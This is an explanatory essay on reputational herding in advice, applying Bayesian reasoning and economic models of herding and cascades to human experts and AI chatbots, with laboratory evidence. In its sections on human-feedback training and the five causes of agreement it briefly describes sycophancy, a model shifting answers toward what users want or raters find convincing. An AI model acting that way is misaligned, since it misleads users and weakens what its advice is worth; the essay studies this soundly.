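# Reputational herding in advice from AI systems and human experts

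## Why agreement among advisers can carry little information

Reputational herding means reporting the expected or common view, against one's own evidence, in order to look competent. Economists developed the idea to explain why fund managers, bankers and stock analysts so often act alike. It can arise wherever people judge an adviser before they can check the advice, as they now often do with the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user may compare the answers of several chatbots, or compare a chatbot's answer with a doctor's, and feel surer when they match. Developers also rely on agreement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examines the common practice of keeping a training example only when enough AI judges agree on it. How much users and developers should trust such agreement depends on how it came about.

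In June 2026, a few days into the men's football World Cup, the NDTV journalist Abhishek Paul (2026), in *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?*, asked four chatbots which team had the highest probability of winning. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all answered Spain. Claude mentioned that Spain was also the bookmakers' pick, and Copilot cited simulations by the sports-data company Opta, which gave Spain a 16.1% chance, the highest of any team. How much does this agreement tell a listener?

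The six sources that favoured Spain overlap. ChatGPT's answer referred to the "consensus favourite", Gemini's to prediction models and Copilot's to betting markets, so the chatbots were largely repeating what bookmakers and modellers had published. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to predict the 2026 World Cup* (2026) also reports that Gemini based its choice of Spain on simulations, betting markets and team analytics. A listener who had already looked up the odds would learn almost nothing from the four chatbots' answers, while one who had not would learn the favourite from the first answer and little from the other three.

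Chatbots do not always agree on such questions. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported an experiment from the same month in which seven models received identical information on the teams, the groups and the bracket. Four picked Spain and three picked Argentina. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final, as DW reported in *Spain wins second World Cup after beating Argentina in final* (2026). The four chatbots were right, but that did not make their advice informative. Anybody can find out which team is the favourite, and an adviser who always names the favourite is right whenever it wins.

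### Bayes' rule applied to advice

Four terms make this precise. The state is the fact the advice is about, which is unknown when the adviser gives the advice. In this example, the state is whether Spain will win. The signal is the adviser's private evidence about the state. The prior is what the listener believes before hearing the advice. Advice is informative if it changes with the adviser's signal, so that hearing it should change the listener's belief.

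Bayes' rule tells the listener how far to move. For a yes-or-no question it is simplest in odds:

odds after the advice = odds before × P(advice | yes) / P(advice | no)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the adviser would give this advice if the true answer were yes with how often the adviser would give it if the answer were no.

Suppose a listener initially gives Spain a 16% chance of winning, or odds of 16 to 84, and a scout has watched the team train. The scout comes away with a good impression 70% of the time when Spain is going to win and 40% of the time when it is not. If the scout reports truthfully, a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which changes the odds to 1 to 3 and raises the listener's belief from 16% to 25%. An unfavourable report has a ratio of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and lowers the belief to about 9%.

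Now let the scout say "Spain" whatever the impression was. The probability of hearing "Spain" is 1 if Spain is going to win and 1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the listener's belief stays at 16%. The result does not depend on the numbers. The probability of a piece of advice in a given state is a sum over the signals the adviser might have received:

P(advice | state) = Σ P(advice | signal) × P(signal | state)

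If P(advice | signal) is the same number c for every signal, it factors out of the sum over signals, the remaining probabilities P(signal | state) add up to 1, and P(advice | state) equals c in every state. The advice then gives the listener no information about the state, even if the scout has superb evidence.

Most advisers fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the scout reports truthfully half the time and otherwise goes along with the favourite. The scout now says "Spain" with probability 0.85 if Spain is going to win and 0.70 if it is not, so hearing "Spain" raises the listener's belief only to about 19%. An unfavourable report still lowers it to 9%, because the scout makes one only after forming a bad impression. A listener who suspects an adviser of going along with the expected view should therefore discount the adviser's agreement but still give full weight to any dissent.

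### Independence given the state

A listener with several advisers also has to consider how their signals are related. The usual requirement is that the signals be independent, but "independent" needs careful definition. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, use the example of a jury. If jurors 1 and 2 are both competent, a "guilty" opinion from juror 1 makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and therefore more likely that juror 2 holds the same opinion. Competent advisers agree more often than they would by chance because they are all tracking the same fact, so a listener who required uncorrelated opinions would have to reject every competent panel.

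The condition that matters is independence given the state: once the state is fixed, one adviser's opinion gives no further clue to another's. For two advisers,

P(advice 1 and advice 2 | state) = P(advice 1 | state) × P(advice 2 | state)

When this holds, the listener can multiply the likelihood ratios. If four truthful scouts report separate, favourable impressions of the quality described above, the listener multiplies the odds by 1.75 four times, which raises belief from 16% to 64%. If all four scouts have instead read one colleague's notes and report them faithfully, the listener hears the same four reports but has only one signal, so belief should rise only to 25%.

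Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical argument for the wisdom of crowds, also relies on this condition. If voters are independent given the state and each is right more often than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Real groups rarely meet this condition, because the state is seldom the only thing their members have in common. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunshine disposes jurors to think well of the defendant. Even a listener who knew the defendant was innocent would then, on hearing one juror say "innocent", think the next juror more likely to say it, because the first verdict is evidence of sunshine. Shared evidence has the same effect. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*,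 point out that jurors in a courtroom respond to one body of evidence, and argue that the same is often true of expert panels. The jurors may be independent given that evidence without being independent given the truth. If the evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them, and adding jurors does not help. In the World Cup example, the shared evidence was the published odds and simulations.

### The effective number of advisers

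Independence either holds or fails, and in practice a listener wants to know how badly it fails. For advisers who give numerical estimates there is a convenient measure. Let each of n advisers report the true value plus an error that averages zero. Let every error have the same variance σ², and let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ. The sum of the errors then contains n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

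variance of the average error = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

With m independent advisers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent advisers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

For ten advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Eight of the ten have in effect vanished, and recruiting more hardly helps:

| Error correlation ρ | 10 advisers are worth | 100 advisers are worth | Ceiling, however many |
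|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of voting and routing among AI systems, splits the variance of each adviser's error, σ², into a part common to all advisers, ρσ², and a part specific to each one, (1−ρ)σ², where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging shrinks the individual part but leaves the common part unchanged, so however many advisers are consulted, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones.

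Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, suggests that ten similar human experts may be worth two or three independent ones, which by the formula implies an error correlation of roughly 0.26 to 0.44. Gaba also mentions an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. That figure needs some caution because the formula uses the correlation of errors, and forecasts can correlate because managers are all responding to the same real demand. Error correlations have been measured directly for language models. For example, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between small models.

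The effective number describes the precision of an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. They also show that when a subgroup of judges shares a blind spot, the measured average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Nor does the effective number measure how informative each adviser is. Ten advisers who all repeat the listener's own prior have perfectly correlated errors and an effective number of 1, but the listener gains nothing from them because even one such adviser is uninformative.

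### Training on human judgments

A human adviser may shade an answer to protect a career. A language model has no career, but its training rewards some answers over others, and for many kinds of answer the reward depends on human opinion. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this method in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then pay people, called raters, to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and use these choices to fit a reward model, a second system that assigns any answer a score r. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, developers commonly assume a Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring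 answers become more likely. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The score will favour true answers if raters can tell them from false ones, and otherwise whatever raters find convincing. Raters also have incentives of their own. Human feedback is now only one part of training. Lambert describes a newer stage that uses verifiable rewards for tasks where a program can check the result, such as much of mathematics and code. But developers still use human preferences, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of its paid workers.

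### Five causes of agreement

Economists met the problem of telling causes apart early on. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, note that many investors may buy the same "hot" stock merely because the same news reached each of them separately. They distinguish this from imitation by managers who are protecting a reputation, and from imitation by investors who think that earlier buyers know something. With language models among the advisers, the list comes to five:

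- Reputational herding is reporting the expected or common view, against one's own signal, in order to look competent.
- Sycophancy is moving an answer towards what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants.
- Copying is moving an answer towards other advisers' visible answers, for whatever reason, and it includes the informational cascade, a run of people who copy earlier choices because those choices outweigh their own evidence.
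- Monoculture is a set of errors that systems share because developers built them alike, without any contact between the systems.
- Honest convergence is agreement that arises because each adviser reports good evidence truthfully.

The World Cup answers fit several of these explanations. Sycophancy is unlikely, because Paul's question gave no hint of a preferred team. But we can't tell from the answer "Spain" alone whether a chatbot copied the bookmakers' favourite, honestly reported the best public evidence, or gave a familiar answer because it had learned in training that raters like answers they recognise.

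## Reputational herding: reporting what a competent expert is expected to say

An audience that thinks one answer is likely also thinks a well-informed adviser will probably give it. An adviser whose own evidence points the other way risks looking incompetent by reporting it, because the audience may conclude that the evidence is bad rather than that the common view is wrong. Economists have worked out when this pressure leads advisers to suppress what they know, when it leaves them honest, and when it makes them overstate their disagreement.

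### Two managers and a market

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, wanted to explain why managers sometimes mimic one another's investments and ignore substantial private information. Their model runs in five steps:

1. Two managers, A and B, face the same investment opportunity, which will turn out well with probability α and badly otherwise.
2. Each manager is either smart, with probability θ, or dumb. Nobody knows which, and that includes the managers themselves.
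3. Manager A receives a private signal, good or bad, and publicly invests or declines. A smart manager's signal is related to the outcome and a dumb manager's is noise.
4. Manager B sees A's decision, receives a signal too, and then invests or declines.
5. The market learns whether the investment was a good one and uses each manager's decision and the outcome to judge how likely that manager is to be smart. The managers care about nothing else.

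For example, let α and θ both be one half, and suppose a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time and a dumb manager's 50%. A signal from a manager of unknown type is then right 65% of the time. If the market takes each decision as a truthful report of the signal, it raises its estimate of the chance that a manager is smart from 50% to 62% when the decision turns out right, and lowers it to 29% when the decision turns out wrong. If A has a good signal, investing gives an expected reputation of 0.65 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.29, or 0.50, while declining gives 0.40, so A does best to follow the signal.

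Now suppose that A has invested and B has a bad signal. The two signals are equally reliable and cancel out, so B thinks success and failure equally likely. If the managers' signals are independent given the state, B expects a reputation of 0.45 from investing and 0.45 from declining, and has no reason to copy A. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding needs a further ingredient, which is that smart managers' errors must be correlated. In the extreme case all smart managers see the same signal. Two smart managers then never disagree, so any disagreement tells the market that at least one of the two is dumb. The table gives the market's belief that B is smart, after A has invested:

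| | B invests, succeeds | B invests, fails | B declines, would have succeeded | B declines, would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signals | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Smart managers see the same signal | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

With shared signals, B expects a reputation of 0.56 from copying A and 0.33 from dissenting, mostly because being wrong alone leaves B with 0.13, while being wrong along with A leaves 0.46. The market can attribute a shared mistake to a misleading signal that any smart manager would have received, which economists call "sharing the blame". B will therefore invest regardless of B's own signal. A market that understands this learns nothing from B's decision, so B's reputation stays at 0.50, and an onlooker who sees two managers invest has evidence from only one of them.

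### Herding without correlated errors

Ten years later Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that correlated errors are unnecessary except in a special case. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that a signal, taken by itself, tells a manager nothing about the manager's own ability. For that to hold, smart and dumb managers must receive good signals equally often:

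z = αp + (1−α)q

Here a smart manager sees a good signal with probability p when the investment is good and q when it is bad, and a dumb manager sees one with probability z in either case. For given values of p, q and z, only one prior α satisfies the equation. In the symmetric case, where q = 1−p and z = ½, that prior is ½. Manager B's indifference in the example above depends on the prior having exactly the value that satisfies the equation.

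Away from the knife-edge, the symmetric model gives a simple rule. An adviser can report truthfully to a trusting market as long as

1−p(θ) ≤ α ≤ p(θ)

where α is the probability that the investment is good, as everyone sees it just before the adviser receives a signal, and θ is the probability that the adviser is smart. The symbol p(θ) stands for the probability that the adviser's signal is right, averaged over the two types: p(θ) = θp + (1−θ)/2. In the example it is 0.65. The rule says that truth pays as long as the signal is strong enough to make the state it points to at least as likely as the alternative. If α is above p(θ), even an adviser with a bad signal thinks that the investment is probably good, and expects to look better by saying so.

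Suppose the managers start from a prior of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and their signals are independent given the state. This prior is still within the range, so A follows the signal. If A invests, the common belief rises to 0.74, which is above 0.65. If B then gets a bad signal, B's belief only falls back to 0.6. B expects a reputation of 0.48 from investing and 0.42 from declining, so B copies A. Correlated errors strengthen the tendency to copy, but B copies even without them. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding is certain to begin in a long enough line of advisers with independent signals, whatever the starting prior.

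They also give an example with a third, uninformative signal, where herding can arise despite independent signals and an even prior. The correction means that a listener cannot rule out reputational herding by showing that several advisers gathered their evidence separately, because each may have separately decided not to report what they found.

### An example with coloured balls

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) turns the theory into a laboratory game. Each ball has a coloured shell and a hidden core. The core's colour is the state, and everyone knows the probability that it is blue. The adviser sees only the shell, whose colour is the signal. The ball comes with probability ½ from an informative urn, in which shell and core always match, and otherwise from an uninformative urn, in which half the shells are blue and half orange, regardless of the core's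 colour. The adviser does not know which urn the ball came from. After hearing the adviser's report and seeing the core, an evaluator estimates the probability that the adviser was informed, and the adviser's pay rises with that estimate.

Suppose the evaluator believes every report. If the report does not match the core, the ball cannot have come from the informative urn, so the adviser's reputation is 0. If it does match, the informative urn would have produced the match with certainty and the uninformative urn half the time, so the reputation is 1/(1 + ½), or 2/3. The adviser's expected reputation is therefore 2/3 times the probability that the report matches the core.

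Suppose that the prior for blue is 0.8 and the adviser sees an orange shell. In the informative urn 20% of shells are orange and all of those have orange cores. In the uninformative urn 50% of shells are orange, and one in five of those has an orange core. The probability of an orange core is therefore (0.20 + 0.10)/(0.20 + 0.50), or 3/7. Reporting orange earns 2/3 × 3/7, about 0.29, and reporting blue earns 2/3 × 4/7, about 0.38. At a prior of 0.6 the same calculation gives a probability of 2/3 for an orange core, and truth wins:

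| Prior for blue | Probability of an orange core after an orange shell | Expected reputation from reporting orange | Expected reputation from reporting blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The switch comes at 0.75, as the rule for the symmetric model predicts. An informed adviser's signal is always right and an uninformed adviser's is right half the time, so p(θ) is 0.75.

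The figure of 0.29 is also the adviser's own estimate of the probability of having been informed, after seeing an orange shell at a prior of 0.8. Orange shells are rare in the informative urn and common in the uninformative one, so an adviser who sees orange has reason to doubt that the shell carries information. Reporting orange would give the evaluator the same reason for doubt, so an adviser who reports blue instead is hiding evidence of poor information as well as betting on the more likely colour.

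An evaluator who knows all this will stop taking reports at face value when the prior is 0.8. The evaluator expects to hear "blue" whatever colour the shell was, and so ignores the report and leaves the adviser's reputation at 0.50. The listener learns nothing from the report either, since its likelihood ratio is 1. A truthful "orange" would have cut the probability of a blue core from 0.8 to 0.57, and a truthful "blue" would have raised it to 0.92. A listener who only wants to bet on the more likely colour loses nothing, because blue is the better bet in both cases. But a listener who would pay for a precaution against an orange core at a risk of 43%, but not at 8%, loses the information needed to decide.

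A suspicious audience can also cause herding where a trusting one would get the truth. Suppose the prior is again 0.6 and the evaluator expects every adviser to say "blue". Saying "blue" then leaves the adviser's reputation at 0.50. The rules of the game allow an adviser to say "orange" only after seeing orange, so the evaluator would believe an unexpected "orange", but the adviser's reputation would fall to 0.44. The adviser therefore says "blue" even after seeing orange. At this prior, honesty and herding are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the audience expects.

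### Why only coarse advice gets through

Most advisers have more to report than one of two colours. An economist may expect inflation of 5%, or be slightly more worried than everyone else. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, asked whether a reputation for good information can support truthful reporting of a signal that varies continuously. "Cheap talk" here means that a message costs nothing to send and matters only through what the audience infers from it. If the adviser has signal s and sends message m, the expected payoff is

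V(m | s) = ∫ W(m | x) q(x | s) dx

where x is the state, q(x | s) is the adviser's belief about the state after seeing the signal, and W(m | x) is the value of the reputation that the evaluator awards on comparing message m with state x. Truth-telling requires that, for every signal s, the message m = s gives the highest value of V.

They prove that truthful reporting fails for nearly all priors and payoffs, even over a small range of signals, as long as the signal and the state together reveal something about ability. The problem is easy to miss with yes-or-no signals, because an adviser with only two possible reports may strongly prefer the true one, as at a prior of 0.6 in the ball game. With a continuous signal, the adviser can always shade the truth slightly, and usually benefits from some shading.

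Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and an economist's private signal is 5%. Because signals are noisy, the economist's best estimate lies in between, say 3.5%. If the evaluator takes reports to be raw signals and judges economists by how close these are to the outcome, the economist does better to claim a signal of 3.5% than one of 5%. An evaluator who knows about this shading can try to undo it by reading a report of 3.5% as a signal of 5%. But the economist still wants to be credited with a signal of 3.5%, and will now report 2.75%, which the evaluator would read as 3.5%. Each correction gives the economist a reason to shade again, so no rule for converting reports into exact signals can last. In this example, the economist can still credibly report whether the signal was above or below 2%, because an economist with a signal well above 2% does not want the evaluator to think it was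 below.

In this example, experts always shade their forecasts towards the prior, because a forecast far from what everyone expects is likely to look like noise. Canice Prendergast's "yes men" shade their reports in a similar way, but because they are trying to match their boss's opinion. Truthful reporting can survive in special cases, such as when a signal is either exactly right or pure noise, so that any altered report is sure to be wrong, or when there is no prior view to lean towards. The right schedule of cash rewards could also restore it.

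*Professional advice* (2006), a companion paper by the same economists, works out how much information an adviser can convey in one convenient case. The signal s runs from −1 to 1. Its sign gives the direction of the evidence, and its size gives the strength. The probability density of the signal, for an adviser of ability t when the state is x, is (1 + stx)/2. The paper proves that the adviser can then convey at most two distinct messages, so the listener can learn the direction of the evidence but not its strength. If the prior is concentrated enough on any state other than the neutral midpoint, the adviser can convey nothing.

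The limits can be severe. With two possible states and an adviser whose average ability is ½, on a scale from 0 to 1, communication is possible only when the prior lies between about 0.493 and 0.507. Outside that range, no division of signals into "high" and "low" is stable, because wherever the evaluator draws the line, an adviser whose signal falls just on the unfavoured side expects to look better by naming the favoured side. Even the best-reputed adviser cannot be credible at priors below 1/3 or above 2/3. These figures assume a signal structure in which much of the evidence is weak, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for real advisers. The two-message limit also depends on the signal structure, and Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a different one that supports three messages. Their more general finding is that the message is coarser than the evidence behind it. They report that the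 two-message limit also holds for an adviser who cares about the listener's decision, if reputation weighs heavily enough.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that wanting to outshine rivals does not change what advisers report if their signals are independent given the state and their abilities, and each adviser maximises an ordinary expected payoff that depends on everyone's ability. Under these conditions, nothing an adviser says can change what the market expects to conclude about the others. The proof does not cover contests in which the adviser with the highest reputation takes the whole prize, and advisers may well try to differ in those contests.

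### Informational cascades

People also copy one another when nobody is judging them. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described how this can happen when people invest their own money after seeing what earlier investors did. Suppose that success and failure are equally likely at first, that the possible gain equals the possible loss, and that each investor has an independent signal that is right 65% of the time. If the first two investors follow good signals and invest, a third who can tell this puts the chance of success at 78% before considering their own signal. A bad signal would lower that only to 65%, so the third invests either way. A fourth investor who knows this learns nothing from the third's choice and also invests whatever their own signal. The same reasoning applies to everyone after them, so a hundred people may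 invest based on only two signals.

This is an informational cascade. The third investor believes that investing is the better choice and would say so in private, whereas an adviser who herds for reputation may believe the opposite of what the advice implies. The two mechanisms often produce the same behaviour, and they coincide exactly in the symmetric model with independent signals and equal stakes. But Ottaviani and Sørensen show that each can occur without the other. Changing the stakes in the two-manager example, which has an even prior, is enough to produce such a case.

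Suppose first that success brings a gain of 150 and failure a loss of 100, and that signals are independent. A has invested on a good signal and B has a bad one, so the chance of success is again one half and the expected gain from investing is 25. An owner in B's position would invest whatever the signal, which is a cascade. A manager who cares only about reputation expects a reputation of 0.45 whether they invest or decline, and so has no reason to suppress the signal. If B is such a manager and follows the bad signal by declining, the employer forgoes an expected gain of 25, but later investors learn B's signal. Career concerns sometimes make decisions more informative than an owner's interest in profit would.

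Now suppose success earns 100, failure loses 150, and smart managers see the same signal. After conflicting signals, investing has an expected loss of 25, so B would decline if B were the owner. B's decision would then depend on B's own signal, and there would be no cascade. If B is instead a manager worried about reputation, B invests anyway, because copying A gives B a reputation of 0.56, while dissenting gives 0.33. This herding is purely reputational, and the employer bears the expected loss.

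If advisers occasionally receive proof of the state, a cascade in which everyone ignores private evidence cannot form, because no run of earlier choices can outweigh proof. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example in which proof prevents a cascade when signals are independent but not when smart advisers' signals are correlated. In the correlated case, an adviser with proof that the predecessor was wrong can still do better by agreeing, if disagreeing would make both look dumb.

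### When reputation produces exaggeration

The discussion so far has assumed that advisers don't know how good their advice is likely to be. Experienced professionals often have some idea, and this can reverse the incentive to herd. An adviser with excellent information can contradict the common view with little risk to their reputation, so contradicting it becomes a way to look able, and less able advisers will want to do the same. The result is exaggeration, or anti-herding, in which advisers report a view farther from the prior than their own evidence warrants.

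In a 1994 paper on stock analysts, Brett Trueman modelled advisers who know their own ability. Suppose the same is true in the symmetric model, with a prior of 0.8 for "yes". Half the advisers are able and receive a signal that is right 80% of the time, while the rest have no information. If everyone were honest, only able advisers would say "no". But then a "no" would prove ability even if it turned out wrong, so every uninformed adviser would want to say it. In equilibrium, uninformed advisers say "no" just often enough to remove this reputational advantage. With these numbers, they say it about 30% of the time, although they think "yes" is four times as likely.

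A listener should give dissent full weight if the only distortion is that some advisers go along with the favourite. But if advisers know their own ability, the listener should discount dissent as well as agreement. In this example, an honest "no" would raise the listener's belief in "no" from 20% to 50%, but when bluffers also say "no", hearing it raises that belief only to about 36%.

Ottaviani and Sørensen, building on work by Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier, gave each adviser in their model a private hint about their own ability and calculated how strong the hint must be to prevent herding. Suppose the prior is even, each adviser has a 50% chance of being smart, and smart advisers are right 80% of the time. If signals are independent, an adviser with a favourable hint can gain by contradicting a predecessor once the hint makes the adviser at least 55% likely to be smart. If smart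 advisers all see the same signal, that figure rises to 67%. Between 55% and 67%, herding requires correlated errors, so Scharfstein and Stein's mechanism still matters among advisers who know a little about their own ability. Advice is inefficient on both sides of the relevant threshold, because below it advisers make too little use of their own evidence, and above it some of the less promising ones contradict their predecessor without good reason.

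An expert's incentives also depend on what the audience takes a report to mean. Suppose an economist who knows how good they are reports a best estimate instead of a raw signal. The estimate is an average of the prior mean and the signal, weighted by their precision. With a prior mean of 2% and a signal of 4%, an economist whose signal is exactly as precise as the prior should forecast 3%, and one whose signal is three times as precise should forecast 3.5%. Better economists' forecasts are therefore farther from the prior mean on average. *Reputational cheap talk* proves that, with normally distributed signals, every economist gains by moving the forecast a little farther from 2% if the audience expects honest estimates. If the audience expects raw signals instead, even economists who know how good they are still have an incentive to shade their reports towards the prior mean.

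An audience has a harder time restraining exaggeration if it never learns the outcome. In a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, managers act on their own information and the evaluator sees only their actions, so a bold decision suggests precise information. The exaggeration persists in equilibrium in this model, whereas in cheap talk a rational audience corrects for any bias that all advisers share. In Gilat Levy's 2004 model, the outcome is visible and the decision-maker cares about it. As *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) notes, the wish to look able then affects even whether the decision-maker consults an adviser, since asking for help means giving up some of the credit.

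In these results, concern for reputation makes advisers conform when they are unsure of their own ability, when the prior strongly favors one answer, or when being wrong with others damages their reputation less than being wrong alone. Confidence in their own ability has the opposite effect. The results therefore do not support a general claim that reputation makes advisers conform.

### Safe advice and high reputations

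In most of the models above, the truth comes out whatever the adviser says. In practice it often stays hidden. If an expert advises against a new treatment and the hospital takes the advice, nobody learns whether the treatment would have worked. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Safe advice reveals nothing and leaves the expert's reputation where it was. A risky option that succeeds raises the reputation by an amount G, and one that fails lowers it by L. With a bonus b for success, the expert recommends the risk only if the probability of success is at least

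L / (G + b + L)

If success and failure would each move the market's opinion of a newcomer by 20 points, then without a bonus the newcomer will recommend the risky option when its chance of success is at least 50%. A celebrated expert may have less to gain than to lose. If success would add 4 points and failure would subtract 16, the expert requires an 80% chance. A bonus for success worth 12 points would lower that threshold to 50%. Extra layers of approval would not change the threshold, because making the risky option less likely to be tried reduces the expected gain and loss by the same factor.

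The prediction that eminent experts give safe advice depends on how G and L change with reputation. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that as reputation rises, failure becomes more damaging relative to the benefit of success, and they note that the pattern can reverse when this assumption doesn't hold. The prediction also depends on the assumption that safe advice leaves reputation unchanged. If observers expected able experts to find more worthwhile risks, they might think less of an expert who never proposed any.

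In *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019), the audience's reaction to the advice determines how much it learns. Examples include a referee whose rejection keeps a paper obscure, and a film critic who pans a good film by a little-known director because few readers will then see it and discover that it is good. When the prior is already unfavourable, an expert can avoid being checked by advising inaction, even when the evidence favours acting. A higher reputation can make this worse, because the audience follows a famous expert more readily and so is less likely to test advice not to act. Camara and Dupuis find a range of priors in which a less reputable expert can speak credibly when a highly reputed one cannot.

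### The order in which advisers speak

When advisers speak in turn, each report changes the prior that the next adviser faces. In the two-message model of *Professional advice*, with advisers of average ability ½ and an even prior, a first adviser who reports "high" moves the belief to 5/8. That is far outside the narrow range of beliefs in which a second such adviser can be credible, so the second repeats "high" whatever their own signal. In a longer sequence, advisers may report informatively at first. But if each informative report carries at least some minimum of information, only finitely many advisers will report informatively unless the state happens to be exactly neutral, so the belief stops moving before it reaches the truth.

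A chair who can choose the speaking order may be able to get more accurate advice from the same people. Suppose three advisers have independent yes-or-no signals that are right 75%, 70% and 65% of the time, and the prior is even. If the best adviser speaks first, the belief moves to 75%, and neither of the others has a signal strong enough to justify contradicting it. All three agree, and the panel is right 75% of the time. If they speak in the reverse order, the second adviser's signal is strong enough to justify contradicting the first. If those two disagree, the best adviser reports truthfully and decides the panel's answer. If they agree, the best adviser goes along with them. The panel is now right 78.5% of the time. The listener may hear three matching opinions under either order, but they reflect only the best adviser's signal in the first case and the two weaker advisers' signals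 in the second.

Letting the weakest adviser speak first works here because each adviser can weigh the earlier reports correctly. It may not work for advisers who are easily swayed or who misjudge one another's ability. In debates among language models, for example, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that putting the strong model last reduced its influence and the group's accuracy.

Order can matter for a single adviser as well. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* describes a model by Wei Li in which an expert reports twice and receives new evidence in between. When the new evidence conflicts with the old, a more able expert follows it, while a less able one sometimes repeats the first report, so consistency over time is a poor sign of competence. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Bauke Visser and Otto Swank in which committee members exchange views in private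 and then vote. Concern for reputation leads them to present a united front and may distort the decision.

A listener can remove the effect of order by asking advisers separately and simultaneously. Nobody then sees an earlier choice, so cascades can't form and later advisers can't protect their reputations by copying a predecessor. Advisers still have an incentive to herd on the prior. If ten advisers in separate rooms each see a different ball from the game with a prior of 0.8 for blue, and each wants to look informed, all ten will say "blue", including those who saw orange.

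## Evidence of herding among human forecasters, analysts and reviewers

Researchers usually have to infer what an expert believed, because experts who herd do not disclose their private evidence. In a laboratory, researchers give each adviser the evidence, so they know what the adviser saw.

### The ball game played for money

Meloso and colleagues ran their game of coloured balls at Bocconi University in Milan with 94 participants, who each played either adviser or evaluator for all 64 rounds. The prior probability of a blue core was 0.6 in half the rounds and 0.8 in the other half. Before seeing the shell, the adviser chose between reporting its colour truthfully and saying "blue" regardless. The evaluator then estimated the chance that the adviser had been informed, and an estimate of 60% earned the adviser 60 cents. Evaluators had a financial incentive to estimate accurately. The results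 below come from the second block of 16 rounds at each prior, when the players had some experience.

In theory, every adviser should say "blue" at a prior of 0.8, while honesty and herding are both stable at 0.6. Advisers chose the truthful plan 37% of the time at 0.8 and 49% of the time at 0.6. The difference is in the predicted direction, but advisers were honest at 0.8 much more often than the theory predicts, even though an adviser with an orange shell could expect a reputation about 10 percentage points higher by saying "blue". At 0.6, about half the choices were to herd, even though honesty was slightly better for the adviser.

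Individual advisers differed widely. About 41% herded most of the time at both priors (0.6 and 0.8), which the theory allows. Another 30% mostly reported honestly at both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% switched from mostly honest reports at 0.6 to mostly herding at 0.8.

Herding on this scale makes the common answer much less informative. If all advisers were honest, hearing "blue" would raise a listener's belief that the core is blue from a prior of 60% to 82%, or from a prior of 80% to 92%. At the experiment's honesty rates, Bayes' rule gives only 68% and 83%.

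The evaluators misjudged how honest the advisers were. Their estimates imply that the typical evaluator thought advisers were truthful 50% of the time at a prior of 0.6 and 65% of the time at 0.8, although advisers were less honest at 0.8. When a report of "blue" turned out to be wrong at the stronger prior, evaluators put the chance that the adviser had been informed at 30% on average. Given how often advisers herded, the correct figure was 44%. Meloso and colleagues show that this pattern fits evaluators who mistake accuracy for honesty. An adviser who always says "blue" is right 80% of the time when the prior is 0.8, and so looks honest to such evaluators. The evaluators' harshness towards wrong reports made herding less profitable, but it was still more profitable than honesty.

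In other sessions a computer program played the evaluator. One program treated every report as truthful. Another started with all rates of honesty equally likely and updated by Bayes' rule as it gained experience of the advisers. The table shows how often advisers chose the truthful plan:

| Evaluator | Prior of 0.6 | Prior of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 49% | 37% |
| Program that trusts every report | 66% | 34% |
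| Program that learns from experience | 47% | 37% |

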